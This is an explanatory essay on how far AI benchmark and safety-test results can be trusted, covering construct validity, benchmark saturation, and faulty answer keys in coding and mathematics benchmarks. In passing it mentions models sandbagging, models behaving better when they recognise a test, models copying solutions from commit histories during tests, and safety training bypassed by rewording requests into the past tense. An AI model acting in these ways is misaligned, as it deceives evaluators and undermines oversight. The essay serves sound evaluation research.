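# The validity of AI capability and safety evaluations when models reach the limits of the tests

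## What a test result can and cannot support

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system tasks, score its responses and treat the scores as evidence of what the system can do or how it will behave. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text to predict the next word and which companies then train further to answer questions, write software and do other work. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and lists benchmarks among the means of judging those capabilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025)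 cites the article to show that model capabilities now have a place in law, although the law leaves technical experts to work out how to measure them.

All these uses become harder to justify when a model passes nearly everything in a test, or when people searching it for faults stop finding any. The model may be very capable or very safe, but the test may also have been too easy, or the searchers may have looked in the wrong places. The result alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

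### The main kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare many models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K as its worked example. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. The model writes a short answer, which counts as right only if it matches the key exactly.

Dangerous-capability tests look for abilities that could cause serious harm. For example, testers might put a model into an isolated network of deliberately vulnerable computers and record how far it breaks in. Developers often want to conclude from such a test that the model lacks the dangerous capability, a conclusion called a rule-out. Rule-outs matter because many developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold.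 A company may set one threshold at the ability to give substantial help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon.

A model's test results depend on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Much of this work goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Sometimes elicitation only means running the same task many times. In a study that Bean and colleagues cite as a good example of error analysis, Phuong and colleagues ran repeated trials and found that the highest scores came from responses the model produced only rarely. The model could do the tasks, but a tester who made one attempt at each would probably have concluded that it couldn't.

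Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures or dangerous behaviour by people or programs acting as adversaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a simple case in which researchers got past models' safety training by rewording harmful requests, for instance into the past tense. The value of a search that finds nothing depends on the searchers and on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it finds a fault when the fault is there. People who rarely see failures may develop complacency, which means checking a system less than its risks warrant because it has seldom failed. They may also suffer skill decay, the loss of a trained skill through lack of use.

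### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Psychologists met the underlying problem long ago in tests of intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the extent to which test scores support claims about it. In the classic treatment, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

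In their hypothetical example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 none.) Using X to predict sweating needs no justification beyond this correlation and a description of the sample and conditions. If someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition. The correlation with sweating cannot settle which is right, but further evidence can. In the example, X also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation. The claim that X measures anxiety therefore needs more support than the prediction of sweating, even though both rest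 on the same scores.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways in which a conclusion drawn from a test score can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the quality it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than that quality affects the scores. It can lower them, as when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading skill, or raise them, as when some test-takers already know the passage in a reading test. AI benchmark scores can be distorted in both directions too. A model that knows the answer can lose marks because it fails to produce the required output format, and a model can gain marks through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in its training data.

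In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane proposed that testers validate a claim by writing out every inference and assumption between the test responses and the claim, then judging how plausible each one is. For GSM8K, the inferences would be roughly that the scoring program recognises right answers, that the questions fairly represent grade-school word problems, that success on them shows mathematical reasoning, and that mathematical reasoning shows logical reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues accept the benchmark as a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when results are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning. They also note that models do markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, which probably means that contamination has raised the original scores.

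*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts the argument-based view of validity with a correspondence account, on which validity is a feature of the instrument or its outcomes, secured for example by a causal relation between the quality and the measurement. A clinical thermometer whose scale stops at 42 degrees is a good guide to fever but useless for boiling water, even though the causal link between heat and mercury is the same in both cases. For tests near their limits, the argument-based view is more helpful because the same score can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all. It is also demanding, since even stating the intended inference can be hard, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* acknowledges.

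### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers do this work. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, the reviewers answered the same list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its designers made for it.

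Nearly all of the 445 articles had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Test items came entirely from readily available data in 12.3% of articles and partly from such data in another 27.0%. The 38.2% that reused earlier benchmarks or human exams ran a higher risk of contamination. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a lead was real or due to chance.

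These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. It is therefore strong evidence about academic benchmarks but only indirect evidence about the in-house tests that developers use to make release decisions.

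Another way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare its scores with those from other benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73 and a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. A high mathematics score may therefore reflect general ability or model size more than mathematical ability specifically. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and concluded that they can expose substantial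 problems in individual benchmarks. It also cautions that a weak correlation is not always a defect, because some useful measures, such as the Apgar score for newborn babies, combine signs that need not correlate.

### Five conclusions from the same scores

People draw at least five conclusions from test scores, each of which needs its own support: that one model is better than another, that progress is happening at a certain rate, that a model can do some task reliably, that it cannot do the task, and that it will behave safely.

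Testers can rank two models only if they test both under comparable conditions and find a larger difference than chance would produce. If two models score 97% and 96% on a 500-question test, the difference is smaller than its standard error, assuming the results are independent, so it does not support a ranking. A test is saturated when the best models score near the top and testers can no longer reliably tell them apart.

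A claim about the speed of progress also requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Percentages do not provide one, since a rise from 50% to 60% may not reflect the same improvement as a rise from 89% to 99%. One alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Another is linking, which uses tasks or models common to two tests to place their scores on one scale.

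Tests give their strongest support to the conclusion that a model can do something. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability, since a model that has done a task is able to do it. Showing that a model can do something reliably requires more evidence. A model that succeeds at 97% of separate steps will complete a twenty-step job only about 54% of the time, if its errors are independent and it cannot repair them. What a score shows also depends on the grading. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used benchmark set-ups for agents (models that act through tools over many steps) and found no suitable assessment of the grading stage for any of them. It concludes that a score of 82% on such a benchmark does not show that the agent has 82% of the intended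 capability.

Inability is much harder to show than ability, because a model can fail a test for many reasons. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have used a poor prompt or stopped too soon, or the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Barnett and Thiergart therefore deny that current methods can establish any upper bound on a model's capabilities. Yet *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were relying mainly on arguments from inability when they claimed that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

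A claim that a model is safe concerns what it tends to do, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. Tests of behaviour are also incomplete, since users will bring situations that no tester thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that testing before release cannot anticipate every way in which a model may fail. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may also lead the model to behave better in the test than afterwards.

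### The success curve

A simple formula makes the limits of a score more exact. Suppose that a system's ability and a task's difficulty lie on one scale. Then the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the simplest model that test designers use. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve and depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

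| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit of ability | Questions needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 15 points | 2.4 times as many |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | baseline |
| 2 | 88% | 7 points | 2.4 times as many |
| 4 | 98% | 1 point | 14 times as many |

When a system's ability matches the difficulty of the tasks, a small improvement clearly changes the score. When its ability is four units higher, the same improvement moves the score by only one point, and testers need about fourteen times as many questions to measure ability equally well. We therefore say that a test stresses a system when its tasks lie within about two units of the system's ability, so that the system solves between roughly 12% and 88% of them. These limits are a convention, because the test becomes less informative gradually. The test's ceiling lies further up, at the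 highest score or difficulty where it can still register a difference.

The curve is an idealisation. On multiple-choice questions, guessing keeps the lower end well above zero, and a single scale of ability cannot capture a model that is strong in algebra and weak in geometry. The shape has some indirect support. Kearns reports that Owen predicted benchmark scores from the amount of computation used in training, and that a curve of this form gave the most accurate results.

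Suppose a model solves 97 of 100 grade-school word problems. If the questions are sound and the model had not seen them before, the result is good evidence that it solves such problems reliably, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 99% for its true success rate. The result does not show whether the model can prove a research-level theorem, because the test included no such task.

The formula cannot establish how well the model would do on harder tasks either. If its true success rate is between 92% and 99%, its ability is between about 2.4 and 4.6 units above the difficulty of the questions. On tasks four units harder, it might then succeed anywhere from 17% to 64% of the time, even if the curve held exactly. The calculation also assumes that the harder tasks have been placed on the same scale. Nobody has done that for research proofs, which may require abilities that word problems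 do not test. To conclude that the model cannot do harder tasks, a developer has to test it on tasks of that difficulty, with good tools and enough attempts, and see it fail.

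## When top scores no longer separate the systems

MATH-500 contains 500 competition-style mathematics problems. When the problems appeared in 2021, the best model in the accompanying paper, GPT-2, scored 6.9%. By 2025, models from five different companies scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so only about five questions separated the first from the fifth. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses MATH-500 as an example in its study of how 60 benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models.

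### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is approaching the highest that any model could get in practice. That maximum can be below 100%, for instance when the answer key contains errors.

If a benchmark meets only the first condition, it has stagnated. Five models that all score about 40% on a hard test may be stuck at the same obstacle, and the test will separate them again once one of them gets past it. In slides presenting the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended with an architectural breakthrough. Testers often find it hard to tell which of the two states a benchmark is in, because they seldom have good estimates of its noise or its ceiling.

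A test can still clearly separate the best models after they pass the human average, as when people average 80% and the top two models score 85% and 92%. Akhtar and colleagues avoid human baselines partly because many benchmarks have none and the existing ones were measured inconsistently.

Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on which models are being compared. Akhtar and colleagues consider only the top models on the leaderboard, five by default. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* used the gap between the best model and the median one, and excluded four benchmarks where this gap was below 0.05 on a normalised scale. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a score that combines the spread across all tested models with the share of pairs that differ by more than two percentage points. A benchmark can fail the first check and pass the other two. MATH-500 is of little use for choosing between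 the top five models of 2025, but it may still be very useful for comparing small models that run on a phone.

### Why easy questions carry little information

Scores bunch together near the top even when the models' abilities do not, because the success curve flattens there. If four models have abilities three, four, five and six units above the difficulty of the questions, the curve predicts scores of 95.3%, 98.2%, 99.3% and 99.8%.

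The same curve determines how much information each question gives about a model's ability. Let p be the model's chance of solving the question. The slope of the curve at that point, which is the rate at which p rises with ability, is p(1 − p). The result of a single attempt also varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information in the attempt as the squared slope divided by the variance, which is also p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Testers therefore need about 25 times as many questions at 99% to measure ability as precisely as they could at 50%. To match 500 questions at 50%, they would need more than 12,000 at 99%.

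Real differences in ability are harder to detect near the top of the scale, even though the percentage score itself is more precise there. On 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points at 50% and only 0.4 points at 99%, which is five times smaller. But the curve relating ability to score is 25 times flatter at 99%, so the same difference in ability is five times harder to distinguish from noise. Because precision grows only with the square root of the number of questions, compensating for this takes 25 times as many questions.

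*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows the same effect in real data from twelve models that answered 406 benchmark questions on Indian financial regulation. A question that k of the twelve models get right separates k(12 − k) pairs of models. That is 36 of the 66 possible pairs if six models solve it, 11 if eleven do, and none if all twelve do. The study had defined a band of 134 questions beforehand, and this third of the benchmark accounted for 68.9% of all separations. The study concludes that when experts write questions every competent model can answer, they make the benchmark's coverage more complete but add little measuring power.

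### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first of their two conditions into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ (as fractions), estimate how much the difference between them could vary by chance, and express the actual gap as a multiple of that amount:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

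If the gap is tiny compared with the noise, R is close to 0 and the index S is close to 1. The study labels saturation "low" when S is from 0.01 up to 0.3, "high" from 0.7, and "very high" from 0.9.

The result depends heavily on n_eff, the effective number of questions. Ordinary statistics for independent questions would use the actual number, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n by default so that the size of the test does not dominate the result. Suppose the best model scores 96% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best 93%.

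| Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of 500, about 22 | 6.8 points | 0.44 | 0.82 | High |
| All 500 | 1.4 points | 2.09 | 0.01 | Low |

The scores are identical in both rows, but the benchmark is highly saturated with the default setting and hardly saturated when every question is counted.

Some discount on the number of questions is defensible. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar questions, which are not independent, and leaderboards mix results from different test set-ups. Counting every question would also make the formula usually rate saturation as low when the models are equal. If five models had exactly the same ability and their errors were independent, chance alone would typically put the best about 1.6 standard errors of the difference above the fifth, which gives an index of about 0.07.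 But the square root is a severe discount, because it treats 500 questions as 22 and 10,000 as 100.

The effect on actual benchmarks is large. Akhtar and colleagues give the inputs needed to recalculate the index with every question counted for five benchmarks: MATH-500, LiveBench (mixed tasks with regular updates), LiveCodeBench (programming problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts).

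| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index, default | Index, all questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

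With the default setting, three of the five benchmarks have high or very high saturation. With every question counted, only LiveBench still does, right at the boundary, and MATH-500 drops to "low". Counting more questions can only lower the index, so the number of benchmarks rated as saturated under the default setting would shrink or stay the same. That number reflects one convention for handling noise.

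The cut-offs, however, tend to understate saturation. Saturation counts as high only when the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, whereas under the usual 95% test two scores are indistinguishable up to 1.96 standard errors apart. Humanity's Last Exam has "low" saturation on the index, yet with the default effective size its first and fifth models are only 1.23 standard errors apart, so they are still statistically indistinguishable by the study's own significance criterion.

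The index also omits the second condition in the definition. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. This is why LiveBench gets 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as probably a case of stagnation, so their count of saturated benchmarks includes some that have only stagnated.

### Results for 60 benchmarks

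The study began with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 technical reports and model cards that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Akhtar and colleagues kept text-only benchmarks that had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and enough leaderboard data, and required most of them to appear in at least five reports. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size and answer format, and a second person reviewed each record.

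Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts reflect the models on public leaderboards at the time. Some leaderboards were out of date, and the study's example rows list models from 2025, so newer models may have raised or lowered the saturation of individual benchmarks.

Age is the study's main explanation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This raw trend was not statistically significant. The claim that older benchmarks saturate more is based on a regression that controlled for the other properties, in which age had one of the two most consistent effects. The proposed mechanism is that developers keep optimising against the same fixed target until their models converge. That is plausible, but the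 study cannot show it, because older benchmarks also differ from newer ones in how they were made and how hard they were initially.

The other consistent effect was that larger tests were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula. If a benchmark has four times as many questions and the scores stay the same, the default effective size doubles and the index is squared. In the example with scores of 96% and 93%, the index would fall from 0.82 ("high") to about 0.68 ("moderate") without any change in the models. More questions do make a test better at separating models, so the effect is real in one sense. But the regression isn't independent evidence for the effect, because the index it predicts is calculated partly from test size.

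Most other properties made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or other closed answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, although Akhtar and colleagues warn that age may still confound the comparison.

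There is much too little evidence to conclude that keeping a benchmark's questions or answers secret has no protective effect. Akhtar and Reuel make this claim in their slides under the heading "Myth Busting", but one version of the study counted only 4 private benchmarks among the 60, and another counted 8. Since 29 of the 60 were saturated, a random draw of four would contain no saturated benchmarks about 6% of the time. Even if secrecy worked perfectly and none of the four private benchmarks was saturated, a simple count would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Comparing the index values is more sensitive, but four cases still leave room for a large effect in either direction.

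The study supports only the weaker claim that it measured no protection from keeping questions private. Secrecy also helps make scores trustworthy, which the index does not capture. A private test can become saturated because models have mastered the material, while leaked questions can raise all the scores on a public test. Keeping questions private may therefore be worthwhile even if scores bunch together just as quickly.

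### Mastery or a loss of validity?

Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined capability, top models that converge near its ceiling may have mastered the task. Saturation becomes a problem when the test is too coarse or too narrow to show differences that still exist. Their slides call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because people may then believe the models' capability is no longer in question.

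In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon (2026) argues that a benchmark score supports a claim about a system's capability only if someone has validated the benchmark for that particular system. The same score can justify different conclusions about two systems with different optimisation histories. Suppose that two models both score 97% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but one learned mathematics from a broad range of text and the other trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K. The score may be decent evidence of mathematical reasoning in the first model, but it may show little beyond skill at that style of problem in the second.

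On this view, saturation is evidence about whether the test is still valid for the systems that saturated it. Schmon illustrates the argument with GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Schmon also proposes that benchmark papers include a "Validity Transfer Report" stating the assumptions behind applying a test to new systems.

Schmon is right that validity does not transfer automatically, but it is less clear how much we can learn from saturation alone. We would expect a high score from a model that has mastered the task, and also from one optimised narrowly for the test. If both explanations predict the score about equally well, it gives us little reason to favour either. A sudden rise on one benchmark while scores on similar ones stay flat would be stronger evidence of narrow optimisation, as would a large drop on fresh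 questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues noted such a drop for GSM8K, which gives Schmon's worry some support in that case.

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul tested how well scores and rankings hold up when the questions change. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, the rankings of models from the same cohort stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation above 0.9. Scores fell when a successor benchmark had a new structure. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software, they fell from 93.9% on the Verified version to 77.8% on Pro, though the ranking held. Between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, scores fell from 84.6% to 0.37%.

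The second drop is striking, but it doesn't prove that the earlier score was meaningless, because ARC-AGI-3 tests something different and a model can be good at one task and bad at another. Paul's results do show that a claim about which model is better can remain true when a claim about a general capability fails, because a consistent test is enough to compare models but not to establish a general capability, which requires a valid test.

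The disagreement is largely about how broad a conclusion people draw. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes solving problems on mathematics tests from a broader ability to reason, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that more general inferences need stronger conditions and more evidence. A model that saturates a mathematics benchmark may well have mastered problems like the ones in it, but Schmon's demand for fresh validation seems justified for the claim that the model can reason in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is similarly moderate about the 60-benchmark study, treating it as a reason to distrust small score differences and not as proof that the saturated benchmarks are invalid.

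### What the transcripts still reveal

A score leaves out most of what happens in a test. Two models may get the same score for solving a problem, even if one solved it directly and the other made several mistakes first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether transcripts, the full records of how models solved each task, can separate models when their scores no longer do.

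The experiment simulates saturation using past model releases. For each half-year, the researchers took the three strongest models of the previous half-year and treated every question that all three had solved as saturated. They then tested how well several methods could predict each new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions. The methods used only correct solutions to the saturated questions, along with solutions from older models of known ability. The main test covered 16 models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

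The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs. Its squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the baseline's. No other method did significantly better than the baseline, including measures of length and writing style, which suggests that the useful information lies in how a model works rather than how its answers look. Removing the models' written reasoning from the transcripts more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science.

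This is promising, but the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that each new model has the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Even so, the method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested in mathematics and science. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first "reasoning models" of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method therefore failed when a new kind of model appeared, which is when a developer would most want a warning. It also relies on written reasoning, which companies with closed models do not always release.

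### Which conclusions survive

Of the five conclusions that people draw from test scores, a ranking of the top models is the first to become invalid. If their scores differ by less than the noise, their order on the leaderboard is no basis for choosing between them. Rankings of models whose scores are far apart remain valid, and transcripts or harder questions may reveal some of the differences between the top models that the scores no longer show.

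Scores near a benchmark's ceiling also can't support claims about the rate of progress. A benchmark can show that models improved a great deal as scores rose from 6.9% to 99%, but near the ceiling the success curve predicts flat scores whether ability is still rising quickly or has stopped. Scores that level off well below the ceiling are better evidence of a real pause on that kind of task.

A top score best supports the conclusion that a model can do the tested tasks reliably, provided that the questions are sound and the model had not seen them before. But even a model that solves 500 out of 500 independent questions could have a failure rate of up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If every step of a twenty-step job carried a 0.6% risk of failure and the model could not correct its mistakes, about one job in nine would fail.

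A saturated test cannot support a claim that a model lacks a capability, because the model fails almost none of it. This matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer that ruled out a capability because earlier models failed the test cannot rule it out on the same grounds for a new model that passes nearly everything. The new model may still be unable to cause the harm, since the real task may be harder than the test, but the developer will need other evidence to show this.

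A saturated capability test provides almost no evidence about safe behaviour. Even when a model correctly refuses every harmful request in a safety test, the result shows only that it refuses those requests in that wording. Paul found that two models that both scored 100% differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to paraphrasing.

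## Faulty and leaked questions near the top of the score range

Most benchmarks contain some questions where a correct answer is marked wrong, because the answer key has an error or the grading program rejects good answers. These faults hardly matter while models make many real mistakes. As models improve, the faulty questions account for a larger share of the remaining errors, and eventually for most of the gap between the best score and 100%.

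Suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions and that 25 of them are unsolvable as marked. If d is the faulty share of the questions (here 5%) and p is the model's success rate on the sound ones, then the share of its failures that comes from defects is

d / (d + (1 − d)(1 − p))

| Sound questions solved | Score on the whole test | Failures on sound questions | Failures on faulty questions | Share of failures due to defects |
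|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 237.5 | 25 | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 47.5 | 25 | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 9.5 | 25 | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 0 | 25 | 100% |

Defective questions also hide progress near the top of the score range. A model that goes from 98% to 99% on the sound questions has halved its errors on them, but its total failures can fall by only 14% because it still fails the defective questions.

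A perfect model would score 95% on this test. To score 97%, a model has to give the wrong answer listed in the key on at least ten of the 25 faulty questions. It may have memorised those answers, guessed them, or made the same mistakes as the question writers. A tester who knew about the 25 questions should therefore trust a score of 97% less than one of 94%.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

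SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from the history of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

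OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow. For instance, one task's tests load a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

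The figure of 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones a model tended to fail, and faulty tasks are bound to be more common in that group. In the example above, only 5% of the questions are faulty, but they make up 34% of the failures of a model that solves 90% of the sound ones. The audit also provides little evidence about the other 362 tasks, some of which may have tests so lenient that bad repairs pass. If the engineers' judgements were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, have serious flaws.

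If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. But Paul's comparison of benchmark versions includes a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which requires passing at least 51 of the 82. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be passable with a lucky or well-informed guess. The other obvious explanation is that the model had prior exposure to the solutions.

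OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%).

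OpenAI ran every stage of this review itself, using engineers it had trained on its own list of defects, and it reports no outside check of the results. It also develops models that compete on the benchmark. The agreement between the two routes gives only limited reassurance, because both started from the same 286 tasks and neither could find a defect that the filter had missed.

The scores are hard to reconcile with the audit. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but on the lower count only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of the successes must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete repairs pass, but the agents put only about 30 tasks in that category. That leaves around 26 successes on tasks whose flaws should have made them harder to pass. The audit may have been too strict, or models may have had information they should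 not have had. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during the test.

### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist at least several hours. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains it and divides the problems into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, 42% in total.

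Eight months earlier, Epoch had thought that far fewer of the benchmark's problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled more than a hundred runs of various models on Tiers 1–3 and found that 165 of the 290 private problems had been solved at least once. Epoch guessed that further runs would not take the share solved past 70%. It had originally estimated that 7% of problems were faulty, assumed 10% to be cautious, and concluded that the remaining 20% or so were probably beyond the models of the time.

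The revision undermines that conclusion. It changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, and 125 of the private problems had never been solved in the pooled runs. The two groups are not necessarily the same, but we expect faulty problems to be overrepresented among those that no model solved. Much of the apparent limit on the models' ability may therefore have come from faults in the test. Running a model many more times makes it less likely to miss a problem by chance, but does not correct a wrong answer key.

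The errors also made the benchmark look further from saturation than it was. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the maximum score on the original Tiers 1–3 was about 57%. OpenAI reported 51.7% for GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, which would have been close to that maximum. The true maximum was probably somewhat higher, because models may have been able to pass some of the faulty problems.

After the correction, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported similar rankings but higher scores across the board. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The errors had therefore made models seem less capable of this mathematics than they were, but had little effect on how they ranked against each other.

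The effect of the correction itself is harder to estimate. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 private problems on the old Tier 4, or 35.4%, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% on the new one. The revision affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so roughly 30 of the 48 private ones were already sound. GPT-5.5 had solved at most 17 of those 30, or about 57%. If the corrected problems are about as hard as the rest, the correction explains a rise to about 57%. The remaining 18 points probably reflect chance and differences between the two runs, such as how long the model was allowed to reason.

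### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) covers dozens of academic subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and human experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%, so experts who have checked the answers disagree about how many are wrong.

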